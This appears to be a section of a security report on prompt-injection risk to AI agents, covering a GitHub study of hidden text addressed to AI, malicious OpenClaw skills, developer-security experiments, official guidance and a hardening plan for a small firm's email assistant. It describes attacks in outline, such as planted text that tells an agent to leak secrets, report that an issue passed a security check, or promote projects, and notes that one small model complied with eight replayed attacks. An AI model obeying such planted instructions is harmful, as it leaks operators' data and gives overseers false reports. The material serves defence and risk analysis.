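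About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141, but in 60% of those the only hidden text was what GitHub had copied from a project's own forms. The researchers reviewed the rest by hand and confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI, or 16 per million of all items searched.

Almost all of the items were benign. In two-thirds of them, projects were coordinating their own agents, for example with a note claiming a task so that other agents leave it alone. Another 16% influenced what an agent wrote, often by asking an AI reviewer to use a particular language. About 15% restricted agents or tried to expose them, for example by asking any automated agent to add robot emojis to its title. Only 43 items, or 2%, were attacks on somebody else's agent, an overall rate of about one in 3.3 million.

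Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal secrets, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by telling it to report that an issue had passed a security check. The other 16 tried to get the agent to do an unrelated task. Eleven of those came from one account and told agents to promote its projects. Some were probably tests by security researchers, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked.

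The average rate is a poor guide for any particular project. Between March and August 2026, four of the attacks targeted Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent with a public repository. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the first and last of these attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart, so roughly one item in 2,000 was an attack. That is more than 1,000 times the average. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on projects belonging to six large technology companies.

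The true number of attacks is higher than 43, because the study counted only hidden text. It would have left out the January attack on Cline, in which the instruction was in the issue's visible title. But most of the attacks it counted would probably fail against a good model. When Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five current models, four never complied. The fifth, a small and fast one, complied with eight, and small models are a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue.

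Hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled between June and September, from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million, but attacks did not contribute to this growth. The researchers found 15 attacks in June, 11 of them from the same account, then five in July, eight in August and four in September.

### What security companies detect

Security companies can see some of the private traffic that crawls miss. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what the company observed. Detections of short ones stayed about the same. The company considers this a sign of more indirect injection, because hostile text in a web page or document usually arrives as part of a long prompt.

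That is a reasonable inference, but the company measured how long the prompts were, not how they arrived. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a page promoting the report, nevertheless has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". The rise may also be partly due to more customers adopting agents, which added more web pages, documents and tool results to their prompts.

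Detections can also be false alarms. In the GitHub study, the stronger of the two language models labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and the human reviewers agreed on only 32. Check Point's detector may be far more accurate, but when real attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate could account for much of a figure near 1%.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out that the same sentence can be an injection or a legitimate command, depending on what the user asked for. A crawler has no user request to compare the sentence with. Some text addressed to agents is even meant to protect them. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins an article about web injections by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

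The tools that developers install may be a more likely source of injections than a random web page. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports 392 confirmed injections in the descriptions of installed tools, which would affect at most about 4% of the environments. But an agent reads a tool's description whenever that tool is loaded, so one bad installation can expose the agent to an injection every day.

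### How many OpenClaw skills are malicious

OpenClaw's skills belong to two layers at once, because they contain instructions for the model and often code for the machine. Published counts of bad skills range from a few dozen to more than a third of a marketplace, largely because researchers have counted different things:

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | Not applicable | Malicious skills in one campaign, ClawHavoc | 44 |
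| Snyk | 3,984 from two marketplaces | At least one critical security issue | 13.4% (about 534) |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Any security flaw | 36.8% (about 1,467) |
| Check Point Research | 221 for OpenClaw | Code patterns that could allow command injection | 43% (about 95) |
| Check Point Research | The same 221 | Requests for more credentials than the skill needs | 70% (about 155) |

Only the ClawHavoc count is a count of malicious skills. Most of the flawed skills are probably not attacks, since a careless developer can request too many permissions without meaning any harm. The two companies also examined different collections, and a sample of 221 skills may not resemble a whole marketplace.

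Other accounts of ClawHavoc put the number of malicious skills in the hundreds, not 44. The counts may come from different dates, or researchers may disagree about which skills belonged to the campaign. The number of victims is also unclear. Check Point Research reports more than 12,500 downloads of the 44 skills, but one person can download several skills, and a download doesn't prove that anybody ran the code.

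Even so, ClawHavoc probably did more damage than all the injections found on GitHub. Its skills installed a credential-stealing program. An analyst could classify such an attack as one through data, because the operator accepted a stranger's package, as one on the runtime, because the package ran code, or as credential theft, because of what the operator lost. The comparison between layers depends on this choice, and there seems to be no standard way to make it.

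### Ports and stolen keys

Attackers do target the layers that operators talk about most. Check Point Research describes the Bissa Scanner campaign, which stole credentials for AI services from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had accidentally left exposed online. It also cites the monitoring company GreyNoise, which recorded about 91,000 attack sessions against AI deployments in one quarter, or roughly 1,000 a day. In another campaign, attackers took over unsecured computing clusters and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

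These numbers can't be compared directly with the web and GitHub counts. The 91,000 sessions were attempts, and one automated scanner can make thousands of them. The 30,000 files are closer to a count of successes, though the developers who exposed them may not have been running agents. Nobody has followed a sample of operators for a year and recorded which attacks reached them and which succeeded.

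Public evidence of real losses is much stronger for stolen keys and exposed servers than for prompt injections. Check Point Research ranks conventional attacks on AI infrastructure "among the most actively exploited". This evidence supports operators who worry most about ports and keys, unless injections are causing losses that nobody notices.

### Which attacks come to light

Anyone can find an open port from outside, and a monitoring company can count attacks on ports by putting its own machines online and waiting. A stolen key may show up as an unexpected bill or a listing on a criminal forum. But a successful injection may leave only a forwarded email that looks like the assistant's normal work.

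Uneven detection could greatly distort the public record of attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that in one year 100 operators lose data through open ports and another 100 lose data through hostile text. If half of the break-ins through ports become known but only one in 20 of the injections does, the public record will contain 50 break-ins and five injections. Ports will look ten times as dangerous, although the two routes did equal harm. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the published figures for the difference.

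Some injections are also recorded as other kinds of attack. In the Cline case, an investigator who found only the misused publication token would have recorded a credential theft.

Other biases make injections look more common than they are. Injections draw attention because they are new, and companies that sell defences against them have a reason to publicise them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* opens by describing a web filling up with traps for AI agents, but one of the two reports it covers, from Google, found mostly pranks and crude experiments. Searches can also mistake discussions of injection for attacks. When Nakibly and Babo tried a keyword search on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false alarms, including 41 security discussions or tests of defences.

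### What the rates would mean for one mailbox

None of these measurements covers a small firm's email. If the partners receive 50 emails a day, they could borrow a rate from another channel, but the answer depends almost entirely on which one they choose:

| If hostile emails were as common as... | Rate | Average wait for the partners |
|---|---|---|
| attacks on GitHub in general | 1 in 3.3 million | 181 years |
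| web pages with any injection | 1 in 124,000 | 6.8 years |
| attacks on the Gemini CLI project | About 1 in 2,000 | 40 days |
| injections in résumés | About 1 in 100 | 2 days |

The partners' mailbox differs from all four. Few outsiders know that an assistant reads it, so attackers have less reason to target it than to target the Gemini CLI project. But email costs almost nothing to send, and an attacker can try the same message on thousands of firms without knowing which of them use an agent. That kind of attack becomes more profitable as more firms connect agents to their mail, so a low rate in 2026 would be weak evidence of a low rate in 2027.

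The partners' next hour of work may be better spent on a route other than the most common one. If their gateway were still open to the internet, closing it would come first, because attackers constantly look for open ports and the fix takes a minute. But their assistant has no open ports, and its token works for only one mailbox. More work on the gateway would gain them little, while an email from a stranger can still reach the assistant at any time.

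## What would move effort toward the data channel

The two partners with the invoice assistant would need a reason to spend their next hour on the risk from incoming mail. A news story, an on-screen warning, a one-click setting or a clause in a client's contract might prompt them. Which would work best depends on why operators neglect hostile text, because each of the four explanations implies a different remedy.

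### Four explanations, four remedies

| Explanation | Remedy | What operators should then do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous threats draw the effort | Publicise real victims of injection and what they lost | Restrict what their agents do with incoming content | They remember the victims but change nothing |
| Tools define the job | Make the audit warn about agents that read strangers' text and can act on it | Change the setting, even if they have never heard of a victim | They see the warning and ignore it |
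| Costs and liability explain the pattern | Make protection take one click, or make operators pay for clients' losses | Add protection without any new publicity | They leave even free protection switched off |
| Containment should come first | Make limits on an agent's actions easy to install | Adopt the limits and skip the filters | They adopt filters just as readily |

The effects of these remedies are hard to tell apart in practice, because a new setting also reminds people of the danger it addresses. OpenClaw's developers could separate two of them in an experiment by showing a random half of operators a warning that their agent reads strangers' mail and can write to anyone, and independently giving a random half a button that restricts sending. If the warning alone led many operators to change their settings, they had probably overlooked the danger. If the warning did little without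 the button, the effort of changing settings was probably holding them back.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on people who operate agents. The closest experiments involve people writing ordinary software.

### Where developers look for answers

In an experiment by Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), 54 people, mostly students, added four features to an Android app, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and another only two books. The rest could use anything. The experimenters did not mention security. Every feature had a secure and an insecure solution, and the experimenters had checked that each source contained a secure one.

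| Source allowed | Tasks attempted | Working and secure | Working but insecure | No working solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 52 | 18 | 3 | 31 |
| Stack Overflow | 52 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Books | 56 | 27 | 10 | 19 |
| Free choice | 56 | 19 | 10 | 27 |

The documentation group and the Stack Overflow group each produced 18 secure solutions, which were 86% and 51% of their working solutions. The documentation group wrote fewer insecure solutions mainly because it finished fewer tasks, so its higher percentage isn't strong evidence for official documentation. The group using books did best, with one and a half times as many secure solutions as either of these groups.

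Participants who could use any source visited the official documentation more than Stack Overflow, yet their results were closer to the Stack Overflow group's. As time ran out, they often copied code from Stack Overflow. This fits the view that tools define the job, because everyone had access to a secure answer and many used whatever was easiest to paste. An OpenClaw beginner can paste the audit command from a guide, but no equally simple command restricts an agent after it reads a stranger's email.

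The task most like setting up an agent was to add a button that calls customer support. The secure solution opens the phone's dialler with the number filled in, which requires no permission, while the insecure one asks for permission to place calls. Only 22% of participants reported thinking about security in this task, compared with 80% in one about encrypted connections. People trying to make a feature work may not readily see a permission as a security decision.

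### What happens when somebody asks

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested whether developers protect users' passwords without being told to. They gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to build a social network's registration page. They told half the students to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use.

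Some of the students said they would have been more careful for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues therefore posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers online for a similar job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They left one freelancer out of the statistics because he suspected the job was part of a study.

| Participants | Secure when asked | Secure when not asked |
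|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers, first submission | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

Both studies set a low bar for "secure". The developer only had to use a hash function, which turns a password into a code that is hard to reverse. Naiakshina's thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), added 36 developers employed by companies. They did better than the students overall, but asking for security still made a significant difference.

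Half of the students used Spring, a programming framework with a built-in feature for storing passwords safely. Ten of these Spring users were not asked for security, and none of them used the feature. Among the students who tried to store passwords securely, all the Spring users scored 6 out of 7 for quality, while the others scored between 2 and 6. The feature helped only the students who had already decided to store passwords securely. An OpenClaw sandbox that is off by default probably works the same way.

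When freelancers submitted work that left passwords readable, the supposed start-up usually asked them to store the passwords securely. Of the 18 who received this request, 12 then did so, but eight of those 12 scored only 1 or 2 out of 7. The other six of the 18 chose methods that did not count as secure, such as an encoding that anyone can reverse.

The quality problem would probably be worse with hostile text, because prompt injection, unlike password storage, has no well-known right answer. An operator told to "protect against prompt injection" might just add a sentence to the system prompt, as the owners of the agents NVIDIA attacked had done. A request to remove the agent's ability to send mail would be much harder to misunderstand.

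A client's request for security changes what the job is as well as reminding developers about security, so a better result after a request doesn't show that they had simply forgotten. Several freelancers argued that security belonged in the client's requirements. Pay also mattered. When the job description mentioned security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the job for €100 and 14 of 20 for €200. Higher pay also went with more secure first submissions, 11 of 22 compared with 6 of 20, though the difference could be chance. The studies therefore support both the tools explanation and the cost explanation but cannot show which matters more.

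A warning inside a tool is closer to what an audit command could offer. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorski and others with 53 GitHub users, in which 73% of those who received a built-in warning with advice improved their insecure code. That is encouraging for adding a check for agents that read strangers' text.

Neither Acar's team nor Naiakshina's tested people who operate agents. The two partners have no client who specifies how their assistant should work, and unlike a freelancer with a deadline, they can put off the job indefinitely. The experiments are better evidence that a specific prompt changes behaviour than of how much it would change what operators do.

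### What official guidance asks operators to do

Several recent guides offer advice for operators. Agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, announced on 1 May. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a list for agents in December 2025, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce its ten entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The Frontier Model Forum's brief and David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also include advice for people who deploy agents.

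| Guidance | What comes first | What it asks about content | What two people could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Privileges | Filter and check inputs, mainly a task for developers and vendors | Begin with little access and low-risk tasks |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, for OWASP | Hijacking of the agent's goals | Watch for hostile instructions, compromised tools and poisoned memory | Use the ten risks as questions about their own set-up |
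| David C, for the UK centre | Awareness, then limits that do not depend on a model | Mark outside content, and reduce the agent's privileges when it reads any | Most of it, if their software allows |
| Frontier Model Forum | For deployers, isolation and narrow permissions | Do not rely on detection alone | Restrict senders, the visible part of the inbox, or recipients |

All of these guides present hostile content as a serious problem. The joint guidance opens its account of risks with a phishing email that persuades an agent to download malware. But it recommends injection filters in a part written for developers and vendors. The part on deployment, which is also for operators, concentrates on threat modelling, phased access, guardrails and isolation. An operator who reads only that part could end up with priorities much like the Reddit users'.

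The Frontier Model Forum divides the work similarly. It expects model developers to work on injection defences, deployers to isolate agents and check their inputs and outputs, and users to decide which permissions to grant. The two partners are both deployers and users, and neither role gives them control over how well the model resists an attack.

Much of the joint guidance is too demanding for a small firm. It recommends giving each agent a cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of trusted agents and obtaining regular outside reviews. It also advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The partners could easily follow that advice, but it would rule out an assistant with access to a year of invoices.

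According to the Frontier Model Forum, the general security frameworks from NIST, the American standards institute, are still relevant to the infrastructure around agents. The Forum also points out that the best known, the Cybersecurity Framework, dates from 2014 and was not designed for what agents can now do.

The most useful single rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. David C passes this on from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger may ask the firm for a price list but may not search its mailbox, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to search it either. Applying the rule doesn't require judging whether the email is hostile. However, The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

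### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, gives operators a similar question to ask before they switch an agent on. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, gives its three conditions:

- The agent processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems.
- It can change things outside itself.

An agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions. The last condition is broader here than in Willison's trifecta, where it covers only ways to send data out. Here it also includes actions such as deleting a database or approving a payment.

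An operator can answer all three questions from the agent's settings and job description, so the rule needs no detector for hostile text.

The partners' assistant meets all three conditions, so they would have to give one up:

| What the partners give up | What the assistant could no longer do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | Read mail from anyone not on a list | An attacker takes over a listed customer's account |
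| Sensitive access | See old invoices or past correspondence | A stranger gets it to send absurd offers in the firm's name |
| Outside changes | Send, delete or publish anything | A partner trusts a false summary or sends a bad draft |

The main objection to the rule, given in the right-hand column, is that two conditions are enough for serious harm, as in the Cline case. Passing the test therefore makes data theft much less likely but doesn't make an agent safe.

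The rule is also easy to apply too narrowly. Suppose the assistant reads strangers' mail in the morning with no other powers, and handles invoices in the afternoon without reading any mail. Each session follows the rule, but if the morning session saves a hostile sentence to the assistant's memory, the afternoon session will read it. For this reason, McKerchar recommends treating every write to memory as a security event. Operators who split an agent's work into sessions should treat saved notes as untrusted unless they know that no stranger's text could have reached them.

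The rule lets an agent meet all three conditions if a person approves its actions. This is often the only way to keep a useful agent, but it fails if the person doesn't pay attention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through requests may create "the illusion of oversight". McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person only about rare or irreversible ones. The partners could let the agent file invoices automatically but require approval before it sends one to a new address.

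Many operators will object that an agent restricted in this way is no longer worth having. McKerchar, who supports containment, concedes that people usually want an agent that meets all three conditions, and that excessive restrictions have caused pilot projects to fail. The restrictions do make an agent less useful, but how much depends heavily on its job. A research assistant that reads the web loses little if it can't see the operator's mailbox, but an assistant that answers customers about their own orders can hardly work without reading strangers' mail, looking up private records and sending replies.

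### Advice against defaults

Secure defaults reach even people who would never look for security advice, so the history of SQL injection is encouraging. According to David C, those attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves. Better defaults and methods made them rare after a decade of breaches. He worries that prompt injection will follow the same course, with a wave of breaches before defenses improve.

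Programmers had little reason to avoid parameterised queries, which took almost nothing away from a website. Operators would have more reason to avoid any comparable default for agents, because it would have to remove something they want.

Current defaults leave much of the security work to the operator. McKerchar notes that sandboxing is optional in both Claude Code and OpenClaw. Zheng and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenClaw across 47 attack scenarios, where its default protections succeeded only 17% of the time on average. Indirect prompt injection was among the most effective attacks. Their remedy, an OpenClaw skill called Aegis4All, runs audits and guides non-technical users through repairs, but users have to install it first.

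In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) packaged a coding agent with a sandbox, a scanner for skills and limits on its tools, so that a developer could install everything with one command. In a suite of 23 tests, the package had an adjusted score of 100%, matching the best commercial agent with the same kinds of protection added by hand. This shows that developers can ship these protections without weakening them, but not how the package would do against a determined attacker, because the tests only checked that each protection worked at all.

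Gore had also tried content filters, but he dropped them before building the package because he considered them immature and they slowed the agent too much. The package therefore had the same gap as the audit tools, which check almost everything except incoming content. If developers make whatever is easiest to package the default, defaults could make the imbalance permanent, because an operator who installs a "secure" agent with one command has even less reason to ask what it reads.

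Some data-channel protections would be easier to package than a filter, because they restrict actions without judging text. The Frontier Model Forum describes an existing system that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not publicly indexed. An attacker then cannot collect stolen data by hiding it in a made-up address, and most users would never notice the restriction. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent browses without the user's credentials.

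OpenClaw's developers could go further by making the privilege rule a default, so that the software switches off sending, deleting and searching in any conversation that begins with a message from an unknown address. An operator who wanted those powers would have to turn them back on one by one. This seems a better default than another filter, although nobody has measured how many people would keep it on.

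Such a default would annoy people with good reasons to want looser permissions. The Frontier Model Forum mentions recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox, as a poor fit for permissions that expire after each task. OpenClaw's developers also can't know whether a mailbox belongs to a hobbyist with nothing to lose or to an accountant. If the default is too strict, many operators will turn it off and have less protection than a milder one would have given them. The best test of a default is therefore both how many attacks it stops and how many people still have it on after a month.

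A legal requirement would be harder to switch off. A high enough minimum for security spending stopped the attacks in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation, but a legal minimum would not direct the money to the data channel. A rule about actions, such as requiring approval before an agent sends client records to a new address, would be more likely to help.

### Ten hours for the two partners

Suppose the partners are setting up their assistant again from scratch and have ten hours to secure it. The division of hours below is a judgement, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably move two or three of them. The work that prevents the most harm for the least effort comes first, so the partners can stop early.

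| Hour | Layer | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runtime | Install the latest version in a container, close the gateway to the internet and run the audit | Attackers scan for open ports all the time, and the fix is quick |
| 2 | Data | List who can write to the assistant, what it can see and what it can do, then switch off sending, commands and web access | A stranger's email can no longer cause a forward; the assistant leaves drafts for a partner to send |
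| 3 | Credentials | Keep the mail token in a small separate program that only reads new mail, files it and saves drafts | The assistant cannot leak the token or use it to send mail in some other way |
| 4 | Data | Move old invoices to an account the assistant cannot reach | If every other precaution fails, there is much less to steal |
| 5 | Runtime | Limit the assistant's connections to the model provider and the small program | The mail provider no longer has to be on the list of approved addresses |
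| 6 | Data | Have a model without tools label each new email "invoice", "enquiry" or "other" | Hostile text can at most produce a wrong label |
| 7 | Data | Write ordinary software that rejects any other answer and does the filing | The limit holds even if an email misleads the model |
| 8 | Data | Let the software send replies to routine enquiries, written from the public price list and addressed only to the recorded sender | New customers get quick answers again, without exposing private records |
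| 9 | Data | Send the assistant 20 hostile emails, including some that only make false claims, and check the mailbox itself for the results | A setting can be on and still fail to work |
| 10 | All three | Set up a daily list of sent messages taken directly from the mail provider, and practise revoking the token | The assistant's own summary may be false, and Cline revoked the wrong token under pressure |

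This gives six hours to data, two to the runtime, one to credentials and one to detection and recovery. The runtime gets less time because its most important faults are quick to fix. Data takes longer because the partners have to decide what the assistant is for, which they can't do by running an existing command.

Hours six to eight mostly make the assistant useful again. After the fifth hour it is already fairly safe, but a partner has to send every reply. If neither partner can program, they should probably stop after hour five and skip to the tests and the daily list. The small program in hour three could also take longer than planned. McKerchar recommends this arrangement for a company's most sensitive services but could not find a project that provides all of it.

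Ten hours may also be more than the partners can justify. In the earlier invented figures, they expected to lose $100 from an attack on the gateway and $150 from one through the mail. Under Gordon and Loeb's ceiling of about 37%, they should spend at most $92 on preventing both, or about $9 an hour for ten hours. Including their clients' expected losses from the mail attack raises the ceiling to about $258. If the partners value their time at $50 an hour, they can justify one or two hours of work for their own sake and about five if they care equally about their clients.

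How the partners should divide the ten hours depends on the agent. If they ran a coding agent on a laptop that also held the keys to their cloud accounts, they should spend most of the time on the container and the keys, because a stranger's text could then do far more damage through the machine than through the mailbox.
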